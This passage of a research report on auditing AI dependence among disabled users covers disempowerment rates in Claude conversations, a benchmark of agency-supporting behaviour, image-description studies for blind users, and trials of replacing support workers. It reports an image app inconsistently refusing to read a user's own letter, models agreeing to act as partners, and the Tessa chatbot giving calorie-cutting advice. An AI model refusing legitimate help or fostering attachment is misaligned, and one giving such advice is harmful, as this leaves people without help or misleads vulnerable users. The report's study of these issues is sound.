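Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and then fell.

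A shift towards riskier subjects explains at most part of the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, and a new model would probably cause a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. If better models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will complain about mistakes, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

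Ibrahim and colleagues looked for over-reliance in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI and does not depend on one company. They had three language models label 1,339 incidents. The number of incidents involving over-reliance has grown as AI has spread, but their share of all incidents has stayed fairly steady. This suggests that wider use accounts for much of the growth, although the database contains only incidents that someone thought worth reporting.

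Neither source shows how many people are affected. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations individually and could not follow anyone from one to the next. If Mara had ten typical conversations a day, she would have almost three a year with severe potential for distorted beliefs. But the risk is uneven, and a few people may account for many of the severe cases. Dependence also builds up over months, so Mara could gradually stop speaking for herself while making a hundred requests for a script that are each harmless and rated "none".

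Other companies' users and models differ, so Claude's rates can't be used as estimates of theirs. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating rules, so another developer could produce comparable figures. A small deployer would need to adapt the method, because it could expect only one or two severe cases in 2,000 conversations. It would do better to review the moderate cases, with the users' consent, and to link conversations from the same person.

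### Testing a model before people use it

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests only the model, using simulated users. It defines human agency as the capacity to shape one's own future by acting on purpose, and measures six kinds of model behaviour that might support it.

For each behaviour, a language model (GPT-4.1) wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers narrowed these down to 500 varied ones. Each tested assistant answered every message once. Another model, OpenAI's o3, started each answer at ten points and made deductions from a fixed list. In one test, a student asks for help understanding a statistics problem without being told the answer. The assistant loses seven points for giving the answer anyway, four for asking no guiding questions, and so on down to zero. The final scores are percentages of the points available:

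| Behaviour | Average of 25 models | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about missing information | 24% | 62% to 81% for the four newest models |
| Accepts the user's unusual values | 42% | Meta 56%, Anthropic 25% |
| Corrects misinformation unprompted | 40% | xAI 51% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39% | Anthropic 60%, OpenAI 26%, xAI 18% |
| Encourages learning | 34% | Claude Opus 4.1 62%, GPT-5 43% |
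| Declines to be a partner or professional adviser | 33% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 94%, Claude Sonnet 4 13% |

The newest models in the test were GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, so these scores describe the assistants of 2025. They are still evidence that the behaviours vary independently. For example, Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on accepting unusual values. Newer models did not always score higher than older ones. Anthropic's 3.5 models scored around 90% for declining close relationships, while its version 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

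That fall happened at about the same time as the increase in flagged Claude conversations, but the benchmark measures one answer to one artificial message, and the increase has several other possible explanations. The two could still be connected, because a model that agrees to be someone's partner could encourage attachment, which was associated with higher rates of disempowerment in Sharma and colleagues' data. A developer who saw such a fall before release would have good reason to investigate it.

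The scores depend on o3's judgement, but the ranking of the assistants hardly changed when the researchers had three other models do the grading. The researchers also had 468 paid participants assess 900 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual participants' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. This makes o3 at least as consistent as an individual participant, but people disagree a lot about what supports agency.

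Some of that disagreement is about whether the behaviour is good at all. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions led people to accept flawed recommendations more often, so a high score for asking them doesn't guarantee that users will rely on the model appropriately. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer, and they discourage developers from treating the scores as targets to maximise.

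Disabled users show why that warning matters. The test for encouraging learning is fair because its imaginary users ask to be guided. But a blind man who photographs a letter wants to know what it says, and guiding questions would not help him. An auditor could write a second set of messages in which the person clearly wants the task done, and check that the assistant does it without trying to teach.

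The benchmark's other main limitation is that each test is a single exchange in English, whereas attachment grows over weeks. OpenAI considered the longer term in its system card for GPT-4o, which reports on the model's risks. According to Yankouskaya and colleagues, OpenAI warned there that the model's expressive voice could lead users to become attached to it and spend less time on real relationships.

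Their own survey is partly consistent with that warning. People in the UK who used both voice and text scored about 5 points higher on relationship dependency than those who used only text, after adjustment for how often and where they used AI. A similar comparison in Spain showed no significant difference. Neither survey shows that voice causes attachment, since lonely people may choose voice, and people who can't see a screen may have to use it.

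### What developers say their models should do

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, it is acceptable for people to rely on Claude for things they can't or don't want to do themselves, as long as they would endorse this on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they do, Claude should take that into account. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping them find support elsewhere.

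The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on users' ties to the real world. It says the assistant should support people's connections with others, even if they see it as a companion, and should avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself.

Anthropic's standard is close to the definition of a valued goal, and it gives the right result for the blind man, who would presumably endorse having his letters read to him every day. But it is harder to test, because a model's answer can't show what a user would think on reflection. A developer could test part of it with pairs of conversations that end in the same request. In one, Mara has said only that she needs a script for today's meeting. In the other, she also said last week that she wants to speak for herself. If the assistant responds identically, it is ignoring what she told it. In the second conversation,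 it might offer a few prompts first and still write the script if she wants one. Someone has to ask her later to find out whether she endorses the help she got.

OpenAI's rule is easier to test in a model, provided the conversation is long enough. A simulated user could chat happily for an hour, then mention that he might cancel dinner with his sister to keep talking. The grader would check whether the assistant encourages him to go, says nothing about dinner, or makes staying sound better. But an assistant could apply the rule too eagerly. If it kept suggesting that the blind man ask a neighbour to read his post, it would promote human contact at the expense of his independence. The test should therefore include users like him and deduct points for unwanted advice.

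### Cases that only one method would catch

The methods fail in different places, which is the main reason to use more than one:

| Case | Questionnaire | Conversations | Model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara dreads deciding anything without the assistant but never tells it so | Yes | No | No |
| A man sends a message the assistant wrote, then tells it he regrets doing so | No | Yes | Only if the test includes such requests |
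| An assistant confirms a woman's false belief that her neighbours are spying on her | No | Yes | Yes, if the test includes such beliefs |
| A new version starts agreeing to be users' girlfriend | Only once they are attached | Only after release | Yes, before release |
| An office worker can no longer write a clear report alone but hasn't noticed | No | No | No |

The auditor can also use results from one method to decide where to look with another. If Mara's questionnaire shows that she is uneasy about decisions, the auditor can ask to see some of the conversations in which she made them. If the assistant chose for her when she only wanted the facts, the developer can turn that exchange into a test and run it on every new version of the assistant.

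None of these methods shows whether the office worker in the last row depends on AI. He feels confident, his conversations look like ordinary requests for help, and the model may be behaving exactly as its developer intended. To find out, someone has to ask him to write a report without AI.

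## Finding unmet goals and the services that meet them

An auditor may know that Mara speaks in her own words in only two of ten meetings without knowing what is stopping her or who else might help. If her colleagues talk over her, for example, a better assistant won't stop them.

### The gap table

A *gap table* has one row for each of the person's valued goals, including any that the AI was never designed to serve. Here is Mara's after three months with the assistant:

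| Goal | What the AI contributes | What remains unmet | Why | Who meets it now | What that costs Mara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up with work email | Summaries and drafts; she answers 85% of messages on time | Some replies promise the wrong dates | The assistant's meeting notes contain mistakes, and she can't remember the meetings well enough to catch them | Her support worker checks the dates | 20 minutes a week, and the support worker reads her email |
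| Run her own week | A calendar and reminders | She plans only five days out of ten, and the assistant fills the rest | Nobody has shown her how to make it offer choices | Her support worker helps her replan some of those days | An hour a week that they could spend on something else |
| Speak for herself in meetings | Scripts | She uses her own words in only two meetings out of ten | Colleagues don't wait while she finds her words | One colleague, who asks the others to wait | She had to tell the colleague about her injury |

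The auditor can fill in the second and third columns from Mara's goal scores and reliance measurements. They have to ask Mara and the people who help her about the last two, because the assistant has no record of a colleague asking others to wait. The answers also show how fragile an arrangement is. If that colleague changes jobs, nobody will help Mara with the goal she cares about most.

Getting help can burden other people. A blind man's wife spends time reading his letters to him, and the auditor should record that time separately, or the help will seem to burden no one.

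### Causes and remedies

Most gaps have one or more of five causes. The examples below come from two studies. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind or partially sighted people used an AI image description app for two weeks. The other, Rivas Velarde's interview study in Cali, Colombia, was the first step in designing a navigation aid for low- and middle-income countries.

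| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes errors | The app misread medicine doses, confusing figures such as 100 mg and 200 mg | A better model, and a way to check until there is one |
| The person lacks a device, money or a supported language | Most people in the Cali study had smartphones, but many couldn't always afford or get the mobile data that navigation apps need | More resources, or an app that works offline |
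| The person lacks training | People from rural areas got mobility training only after they moved to Cali | Training nearer home |
| Surroundings or attitudes block the goal | A young man waited three hours for his grandmother because he was ashamed to be seen with his cane | A changed environment |
| The goal needs a human presence | A man enjoyed being asked where he was heading by strangers, some of whom became friends | Human company or a human service |

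In London and Heidari's terms, missing data is a shortfall in x, missing training is a shortfall in c, and a hostile street is a shortfall in s. Language can be a barrier even when the app is free. Be My Eyes says its AI describes images in 36 languages, while the service as a whole covers 185, so some users can ask a volunteer for help in their own language but can't get an AI description in it.

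Developers tend to look for causes that a new model could fix, which can mislead them, as the Cali study shows. A focus group of five, asked about the risks of technology, raised personal safety first. One man avoided navigation apps because holding a phone to his ear made him an easy target for thieves. Two women kept their phones in their pockets and listened through headphones hidden under their hair. Another man had tried glasses with a camera that detects obstacles, but said he wouldn't wear them in public because he might be robbed and the glasses looked terrible. More accurate directions would not have helped any of them. A less visible device might help a little, but someone crossing the road would still face drivers who ignore red lights.

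This study examined people's lives in one violent city, so it can't show how common these problems are across poorer countries. It also didn't test a device. But it does show that the same remedy won't suit everyone. The man who made friends while walking would lose something if a device replaced those encounters, whereas one woman said she would much rather get help from a device than from a person, because she would feel more autonomous.

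Some errors can persist even when a model improves overall. *Building A Disability-Inclusive AI Ecosystem* (Aboulafia and Claypool, 2025) explains that AI learns typical patterns, and that disabled people often fall outside them. For example, software that scores video interviews may misread a blind applicant's eye movements. Its developer could improve its accuracy for most applicants without helping this one. The remedy is data that properly includes disabled people, and another way to apply in the meantime. The paper recommends that employers audit such tools before and after introducing them.

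To test a suspected cause, the auditor can first ask whether a perfect answer from the AI would have closed the gap. It would have for Mara's email, since correct notes would give her the right dates, but not for her meetings, where even an excellent script leaves her reading someone else's words. The auditor might then ask whoever chairs the meetings to spend a month pausing after each question. If Mara starts to speak more, her colleagues' impatience was at least part of the problem. If she doesn't, she may have lost confidence through using scripts, and would need practice.

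### What blind users get from AI image description

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built their own app so that they could compare each answer with the photo. Participants took a picture, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions. They used it 551 times between October and December 2024. The first descriptions were good, with 92% containing nothing false. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse, especially when people asked about text or graphics:

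| Result | All 549 answerable questions | 156 questions about text or graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, fully or in part | 63% | 41% |
| Partly or wholly false | 22% | 35% |
| Refused | 11% | 18% |
| Ignored, or no reply | 4% | 6% |

Participants asked another 77 questions that nobody could have answered from the photo, for example because it was blurred or left out the relevant part.

The app used GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, so these error rates are out of date. The participants' ratings are more instructive. They averaged 3.8 out of 5 for trust and 4.1 for satisfaction despite the errors, and tended to be low when participants could discover a mistake. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, and the app answered that there was none. He found out there was because a friend was nearby. Without the friend, he would probably have eaten the cheese and rated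 the answer highly.

The refusals were inconsistent. The app read one man a letter with details of his salary, but refused to read similar details in another man's mail. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that the app hasn't met his need. But he may then have to show a private letter to someone else, and the auditor should record that as a loss of privacy, even though the refusal was meant to protect privacy.

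### Catching errors without seeing the picture

In *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 14 users of Be My AI described how they notice its mistakes. When the app described an object behind one woman, she felt for it, found nothing, and asked someone to look at the picture. Another woman knew the layout of her home well enough to tell that objects the app described beside her dogs weren't there. These checks depend on touch, memory or help from another person.

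Some people photograph the same thing again or try a second app. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) tested whether software could make such comparisons easier. Fifteen blind participants each judged descriptions of nine difficult images, with up to four minutes for each. For three images, they got a single description. For another three, they got a list of nine descriptions, three from each of three AI models. For the remaining three, they got a summary of where nine such descriptions agreed and disagreed, and a combined description that showed the alternatives.

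| | Single description | List of nine | Summary and combined description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as unreliable, per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants who saw the summary caught about five times as many false or speculative claims, with fewer than three times as many false alarms, so they were not simply becoming suspicious of everything. But part of the increase comes from nine descriptions containing more mistakes than one. The comparison also can't reveal an error that all the models share.

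When people had only one description, they most often became suspicious because it lacked detail. Detail is a poor guide to accuracy, since a detailed description can be wrong. An auditor could ask users what makes them doubt an answer, then check whether those signs accompany errors in the app they use.

### When users turn to a person

A user who finds an error still needs the right answer. Eight of the 14 people whom Xie and colleagues interviewed turned to human assistants when they couldn't aim the camera properly. The app could tell one woman that a picture was blurry and ask her to put the label in the frame, but she didn't know how to do that. Another woman said an AI would just report that the room was dark, whereas a person had told her to turn on the lights. Training in how to hold the phone, or a model that gives directions, might solve part of this problem.

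Interviewees also preferred people for questions of taste. One said she was more confident asking a sighted person about her outfit. A person's opinion is part of the answer if she wants to know how she will look to others. Several interviewees thought that neither AI nor a remote helper could replace mobility skills for crossing a street. An app may announce stairs ahead, but a cane or guide dog shows how near they are and whether they go up or down.

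*(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) analyses in detail a hand-off from AI to a person. Laura, a blind woman in Denmark, had spilled something on her bed and wanted to find the stain. She pointed her phone at the blanket and asked ChatGPT's voice mode, which can process live video. It told her the blanket looked clean. She moved the phone, cleared clothes out of the way and asked several more times, but it didn't advise her where to point the camera.

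Laura then called a volunteer through Be My Eyes. The volunteer couldn't see a stain at first either, but asked Laura to move the camera back, touch it, put her hand on the bed directly beneath it, and then move her hand to the right. This connected what the volunteer could see with what Laura could feel, and they found the stain.

The volunteer's main advantage seems to have been that she could direct the search. ChatGPT's voice mode could not respond to the video unless Laura spoke first. But this was one search by one person, and the volunteer came second, after Laura had moved some of the clutter, so we can't conclude that volunteers usually do better.

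Laura called for help because she knew she had spilled something. Someone checking a blanket just in case would probably have accepted the first answer.

### How Be My Eyes and Aira link AI to people

In March 2026, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that it had more than a million blind or partially sighted users and more than 10 million sighted volunteers. Users can call a volunteer, chat with Be My AI or contact the support staff of a participating company, all for free. They choose which to use, so someone who gets a wrong description from Be My AI has to suspect a problem before calling a volunteer.

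Aira employs trained visual interpreters instead of volunteers. Its image chat, Access AI, is free. A user who wants more certainty about an answer can press a button called Aira Verify to have an interpreter check it. Aira also offers live AI sessions, which a human interpreter monitors throughout. Monitoring could catch errors that the user doesn't suspect, but it uses an interpreter's time even when the AI is right.

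Human help from the two services differs in price and may differ in privacy. AppleVis' *Aira Explorer* lists a free five-minute call each day and paid plans for people who need more. In an interview published by Hadley, a charity for people with sight loss, an Aira representative named security as one of the service's attractions, particularly for health and banking information. Volunteer help is free, but the user may not want a stranger to see a bank statement.

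Even a paid check can reduce a user's privacy. Aira runs an optional programme that gives people free minutes in return for data used to build AI. If someone in the programme asks an interpreter to verify an AI answer, Aira may share the images with its AI partner, according to Aira's *Your Build AI Questions—Answered*. An auditor should record this sharing in the last column of the gap table and ask whether users understood it when they joined.

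Xie and colleagues propose two ways to improve hand-offs. In one, the AI detects questions it answers badly, such as those about a person's age or gender, and passes them to a human assistant. In the other, the user forwards a doubtful description for a person to check, much as Aira Verify allows. They expect checking to take less time than writing a new description. They did not test either design. Mistakes could get through the first if the AI does not detect them, and through the second if the user does not suspect them.

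### Measuring gaps, hand-offs and checking

An auditor can use four measures to see how well the AI and other services work together.

The **share of goals unmet** is the number of valued goals that are wholly or partly unmet, divided by the total number of valued goals. It helps to calculate this both for what the AI leaves undone and for what remains after everyone has helped. Mara's assistant leaves something undone on all three of her goals, so the first figure is 3 out of 3. With other people's help, she has reached the expected level on email and running her week but not on meetings, so the second is 1 out of 3. Reporting only the second figure would hide how much depends on her support worker.

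**Share of hand-offs that solve the problem.** The hand-off success rate is the share of all attempts to reach a person, including unanswered calls, that end with the problem solved. Suppose a blind man needs human help 50 times in a month. He tries to get it 40 times, reaches someone 36 times and solves his problem 30 times, so his rate is 30 / 40 = 75%. A service that counted only connected calls would report 30 / 36 = 83%, and one that treated every connection as a success would report 36 / 40 = 90%. None of these figures includes the 10 times he didn't try, perhaps because he was embarrassed to call again, so the auditor should ask about those too.

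Published success rates depend on how success is defined. A Be My Eyes representative told Hadley that "well over 90%" of volunteer calls were successful and that the others usually failed because of connection problems, but did not say in the interview what made a call successful. If a user gets through and still can't work the washing machine, an auditor should count the hand-off as a failure.

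**Waiting time.** The auditor should measure the time from when a person asks for help to when someone begins to help, and report the median and the longest waits. People who gave up should be included. Someone who hangs up after ten minutes waited at least that long, and leaving them out would make a slow service look faster. Aira is open all day and night, but that does not guarantee a short wait. If Mara's support worker comes only on Thursdays, a question she has on Monday about a deadline will wait three days.

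**Time spent checking the AI** includes retaking photos, repeating questions, trying a second app and asking someone else. One person told Xie and colleagues that finding her way with repeated photos could turn a 10-minute task into a 30-minute one. The auditor should subtract checking time from any time the AI saves. If Mara used to spend 30 minutes writing up a meeting, and now spends 5 minutes on the assistant's notes and 15 confirming them with a colleague, she saves 10 minutes. But the colleague also spends 15 minutes, so together they lose 5.

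Less checking can be a good or bad sign. One participant in Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study gradually stopped cross-checking as she got more answers that seemed right. She may have learned when the app was reliable, or started to miss its mistakes. To tell which, the auditor needs to compare checking time with the share of errors the person catches.

### People who stopped using the AI, or never could

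Most participants in these studies of image description found that it worked well enough to keep using it. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues required participants to own an Apple device and to have used Seeing AI or Be My AI, and they acknowledge that beginners' views are missing. Everyone in Xie and colleagues' study was an active user. Chen and colleagues also recruited people who already used such tools.

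This can badly distort an audit. Suppose a council offers an assistant to 100 people, and a year later 60 still use it. Of those 60, 48 are meeting their main goal, compared with only 10 of the 40 who stopped or never started. A survey of current users would give a success rate of 80%, but the rate for everyone offered the assistant is 58%. The survey would also miss most of the gaps, because 30 of the 42 people with an unmet goal are not current users.

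The auditor should therefore sample from the list of everyone who was offered the AI, and contact people by phone or letter as well as through the app. That list still leaves out people who were never offered the AI because they had no smartphone or spoke an unsupported language. Rehabilitation services, charities and community groups can help find these people.

People may have stopped using the AI because they learned to do the task alone, or because their phone was stolen and they couldn't replace it. The auditor should ask each of them what they last tried to do with the AI, why they stopped and who helps them now, then fill in a gap table for them as for any other user. The person's goals still belong in the first column, even if the column for the AI's contribution is empty.

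## When AI is meant to replace a human service

Mara's gap table shows that her support worker checks dates in her emails and helps her replan her week. Mara's employer might conclude that a better assistant could do both, and propose to stop paying for the support worker. An added tool only has to improve on the help Mara already has, but a replacement has to do the support worker's job for every one of her goals, with no one to step in if it fails.

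To find out whether an assistant could replace a support worker, evaluators have to compare the assistant alone with the support worker alone. A study that adds the assistant to the worker's support doesn't make that comparison. Suppose Mara's overall goal score is 45 with the support worker alone and 50 with both. Adding the assistant was worthwhile, but her score with the assistant alone could be 48 or 35.

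### Work that nobody listed

Job descriptions leave out some of what workers do. Mara's support worker is there to go over the week, but she also asks whether the plan for Friday is realistic.

In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the transcript of a hearing in the British Parliament, a senior official described a woman with ADHD who froze while writing a brief for a client. Her support worker calmed her down, drew the information out of her in conversation, and used an AI tool to help put her answers into the form. The woman said she would have given up without her support worker there. A list of tasks would probably describe this support only as "help with forms", which the AI tool would seem to cover.

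An auditor can ask Mara and her support worker to keep a two-week diary of everything the support worker does, including things Mara didn't ask for. Then the assistant takes over for a month while the support worker stays in the room, steps in only when necessary, and logs why. Each log entry describes work the assistant missed. The log will still be incomplete if Mara copes better just because someone is sitting next to her.

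### Setting the largest acceptable loss

Drug researchers have a method for treatments that are cheaper or easier to take than the standard one but might work slightly less well. They call it a *non-inferiority test*. Applied to a support service, it has three ingredients:

- **D** is the average goal score with the AI minus the average with the support worker.
- **δ** (delta), the margin, is the largest loss that would be acceptable. The auditor fixes it before seeing any results.
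- The **95% confidence interval** for D is the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data.

The trial supports replacement only if the whole interval lies above −δ.

Suppose 96 people with support workers agree to take part. Half keep their support worker and half get the AI instead. The outcome is the combined goal score, on which 50 means people progressed as expected. The value of δ is 5 points, which is half a level on the five-point scale for someone with a single goal. The AI group scores 3 points lower on average, with an interval from −7 to +1.

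The data do not support replacement, because they are compatible with a loss of 7 points, which is more than anyone agreed to accept. A supplier might still claim that the AI performs as well as a support worker because the interval includes zero, but a difference that is not statistically significant does not show equal performance. The data do not prove that the AI is unacceptable either, since the true loss could be 2 points. The people proposing to withdraw the service should have to resolve this uncertainty, because they get the saving and the users bear the loss.

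Other results show how this differs from an ordinary significance test:

| AI minus support worker | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Supports replacement, if δ = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −7 to +1 | No | No |
| −3 | −13 to +7 | No | No |
| −3 | −4.5 to −1.5 | Yes, worse | Yes |
| +1 | −2 to +4 | No | Yes |
| −8 | −10 to −6 | Yes, worse | No |

The second row is what a very small trial might produce. In a small trial, it is easy to find "no significant difference" but harder to pass a non-inferiority test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the AI really is as good as the support worker, a trial needs about 63 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing. If the AI is 3 points worse, the trial needs about 390 in each group for the same chance.

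In the third row, the AI is clearly worse but still passes, as the test is designed to allow. Users should have the main say in choosing δ, because a payer could make almost any product pass by setting a large enough margin.

The margin also has to be smaller than the benefit of the human service. If support workers raise goal scores by only 4 points compared with no help, an AI that did nothing would be 4 points worse than a support worker, and with δ = 5 it would pass a large enough trial. Choosing a sensible margin therefore requires a rough estimate of how much the human service helps.

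### A separate test for each goal

Suppose everyone in the trial shares Mara's three goals, and the auditor sets a margin of half a level for each. With equal weights, these differences combine to roughly the same −3 points:

| Goal | AI minus support worker, in levels | 95% interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up with work email | +0.3 | −0.1 to +0.7 | Yes |
| Run their own week | 0.0 | −0.4 to +0.4 | Yes |
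| Speak for themselves in meetings | −1.0 | −1.4 to −0.6 | No |

The combined score was inconclusive, but the interval in the third row lies entirely below −0.5, so people using the AI lose more in meetings than they agreed to lose.

The AI should pass the test for every goal before it replaces the whole service. Statisticians normally tighten the standard when they run several tests, because each one is another chance of a false success. They don't need to here, because one lucky pass isn't enough for the AI to replace the service. The trial does need to be larger, because a good AI has several chances to fail by bad luck.

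An employer with only one worker in Mara's position can't run a trial like this. If Mara agrees, it could alternate weeks with and without the support worker, but it would need many weeks to find out whether the assistant can replace that worker. It is safer to look for a trial with people like her and keep the support worker until there is one.

### Losses that the scores can miss

Even good scores can depend on unpaid work. If the assistant replaces ten hours of support a week, but Mara spends three extra hours correcting it and a colleague spends one, the assistant saves six hours, and Mara has taken on part of her support worker's job. The auditor should measure those extra hours in the trial. Scores may stay high for three months because Mara works through her lunch breaks, then fall when she gets tired.

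An average can also hide large losses in a small group. If 80 users gain 1 point each and 20 lose 15, the average change is −2.2, well within a margin of 5. Those 20 might be the people with the most severe memory problems. Estimates for small groups have wide confidence intervals, so a trial will often fail to show that the AI is good enough for them. A deployer that withdraws these users' human support anyway is assuming the AI is good enough when the trial hasn't shown it.

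An AI outage can leave every user without help at once, whereas support workers don't all fall ill at the same time. The deployer therefore needs enough people on call to cover an outage, and their wages should be included in the cost of the AI.

The last check is whether the deployer could restore the old service. It can cancel software in an afternoon but may need months to find another support worker, and longer for that person to learn how Mara works. The deployer should keep the post funded during the trial and agree in advance on what would bring the support worker back, such as two missed medical appointments or a one-level drop on any goal.

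### Access to Work

Access to Work is a British government grant, started in 1994, for people whose disability or health condition affects their work. According to the National Audit Office's *The Access to Work scheme* (2026), it pays for equipment and assistive software, support workers, travel to work, and changes to vehicles and workplaces. The grant is supposed to go beyond the adjustments that employers must make by law. The Department for Work and Pensions usually approves support for three years. The maximum was £69,260 a year in 2025-26.

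"Support worker" covers sign language interpreters, job coaches, note-takers, people who read documents aloud, and job aides, who work alongside someone and may do the parts of the job that the person can't. They account for most of the money:

| In 2024-25 prices | 2018-19 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on support | £163 million | £321 million |
| Spending on support workers | £101 million | £227 million |
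| Support workers' share | 62% | 71% |
| People with a funded support worker | 10,200 | 20,100 |

Spending on job aides rose fastest, from £6 million in 2020-21 to £64 million in 2024-25. An official told the March 2026 hearing that the average cost for someone with a support worker was £10,500. Under the scheme's principles, support should meet a person's needs in the most cost-effective way, so someone has probably considered using AI.

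Claire Glasman, who has cerebral palsy and works for a disabled women's organisation in London, had funding for a support worker for 32 hours a week from 2016 until her grant ran out in August 2025. In June 2026 she was still waiting for a decision on its renewal. In written evidence to Parliament, quoted by Foot in *Disabled people are told AI bots can replace support workers*, she said that the person assessing her by phone had told her that AI "can replace the existing support worker". She objected that this would leave disabled employees with extra work. The department handling her claim apologised for the delay and said it was looking into her case and employing 500 more staff. The reply that Foot prints neither confirms nor denies what she said about AI.

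This is one person's account of one phone call. The headline refers to disabled people in general, and the article presents AI as one of the justifications for taking support away, but it cites no official document that says so. RNID and DeafATW's *Access to Work* provides some supporting evidence. It is a survey of 358 deaf people and people with hearing loss, carried out by a charity and a volunteer-run support group. It reports that the scheme sometimes offered AI captions as a cheaper substitute for a human captioner or note-taker, but gives no figure for how often this happened.

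None of the official documents sets out a policy of replacing support workers with AI. The National Audit Office's report does not mention AI. At the March hearing, the committee's chair suggested that AI could speed up the department's casework. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's top official, replied that it could help staff sift evidence but he doubted it could make decisions at the press of a button. The only other mention of AI concerned the woman with ADHD, whose support worker was the one using it. The Public Accounts Committee published *The Access to Work scheme* (2026) in June. Neither the report's conclusions and recommendations, as quoted in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, nor the government's response to them mentions AI.

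A staff member could still have said it. Officials told the hearing that the guidance for case managers is deliberately loose because each case is different. Staff can suggest something over the phone without a policy behind it, and a person whose renewal depends on the call may mistake the suggestion for policy.

Cuts to people's support are not evidence that AI is replacing it either. A minister told Parliament in April that the policy had not changed and that staff were applying the existing guidance more consistently, which had altered some awards at renewal (Parallel Parliament, *Access to Work Scheme*, 2026). At the hearing, officials said they had wrongly funded some job aides for all of a person's hours when the rules allowed about 20%. Total spending then fell by nearly 7% in real terms, to £309.1 million in 2025-26, even though more people received payments (Disability News Service,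 *Access to Work figures appear to show spending cuts*, 2026). The department attributes the fall partly to late payments, which make the two years harder to compare, but could not say how large that effect was.

### What the department knows about support workers

The department cannot currently choose a margin for a non-inferiority test because it doesn't know how much its support workers help. The National Audit Office found that the department does not check whether support helped and has never measured the scheme's effectiveness quantitatively. Interviews published in 2018 were very positive, but they don't show how people would have managed without the support.

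Officials told the committee that they had not measured the scheme's effect because they would need a control group of people who qualify for support but don't get it, and research in 2018 had found no ethical way to arrange one. Instead, they had worked out how effective the scheme would have to be to pay for itself. According to HM Treasury, about 17,120 of the 74,190 people who received payments in 2024-25, or 23%, would have to spend a year in full-time work that they would not otherwise have had. The government estimates that it saves £18,000 a year for each person who does. An official said that the department's most effective employment programmes had raised employment by about 11 percentage points.

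This calculation shows what would have to be true, but not whether it is. It also counts only jobs, so Mara would count as a success if she kept hers but never spoke in another meeting. In RNID and DeafATW's survey, 73% of people with an award said it had helped them stay in their job, but only 29% said it had helped them work the hours they wanted.

The committee concluded in June that the department had not done enough to produce evidence on value for money. The government agreed, and marked the recommendation to do further work as already implemented. It promised to keep reassessing whether it can measure the scheme's impact, and to consider more interviews. It also pointed to *Journeys to Access to Work* (2026), a study of applicants' and employers' experiences that is meant to help define any future evaluation.

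The ethical objection is weaker for a trial of replacement, because one group would have a support worker and the other an AI, so nobody would go without help. Participants would have to volunteer and be able to get their support worker back at once, which the scheme can't currently promise. In March, its helpline was warning callers that a decision could take up to 37 weeks, and the average was 106 working days against a target of 25. The backlog was around 66,000 cases, and the government plans to clear it by September 2027, according to Workplace Journal's *Access to Work delays leave disabled workers facing job and health risks* (2026). The department prioritises people about to start a job, but someone like Mara already has one. If she gave up her support worker in January and the assistant failed in February, she might not get the worker back until the autumn.

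### The eating disorders helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, closed its helpline while promoting a chatbot. The helpline had run for more than 20 years, with a few paid staff and up to 200 volunteers. The US public radio network NPR reported that nearly 70,000 people had used it in the previous year. In March 2023, days after its staff voted to form a union, the charity told them it would close the helpline. It cited long waits, more callers in crisis, and the legal risk of relying on volunteers. It pointed people to a chatbot called Tessa, which is unrelated to the Dutch reminder robot of the same name.

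Tessa had better evidence behind it than most chatbots. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use it or join a waiting list. After three months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen by 0.20 standard deviations more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group, a small but real benefit.

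However, the trial could not justify closing the helpline. It compared the chatbot with a waiting list, not with a person on the phone. It also enrolled women who did not yet have an eating disorder, whereas the helpline took calls from people who were already ill. Tessa originally gave scripted replies, but after the trial the company that ran it added generative AI.

In late May 2023, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder published advice Tessa had given her, including to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day and weigh herself every week. This is common dieting advice, but it is dangerous for someone with anorexia. The charity took the chatbot down, and by early June people could use neither Tessa nor the helpline.

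The charity said it had never meant Tessa to replace the helpline, and the chatbot's designers agreed that it was not built to do so, but the helpline's staff thought they were being replaced. The dispute matters little to callers. When an owner closes a human service and directs people to a machine, auditors should test the machine as a replacement, even if the owner says it isn't one.

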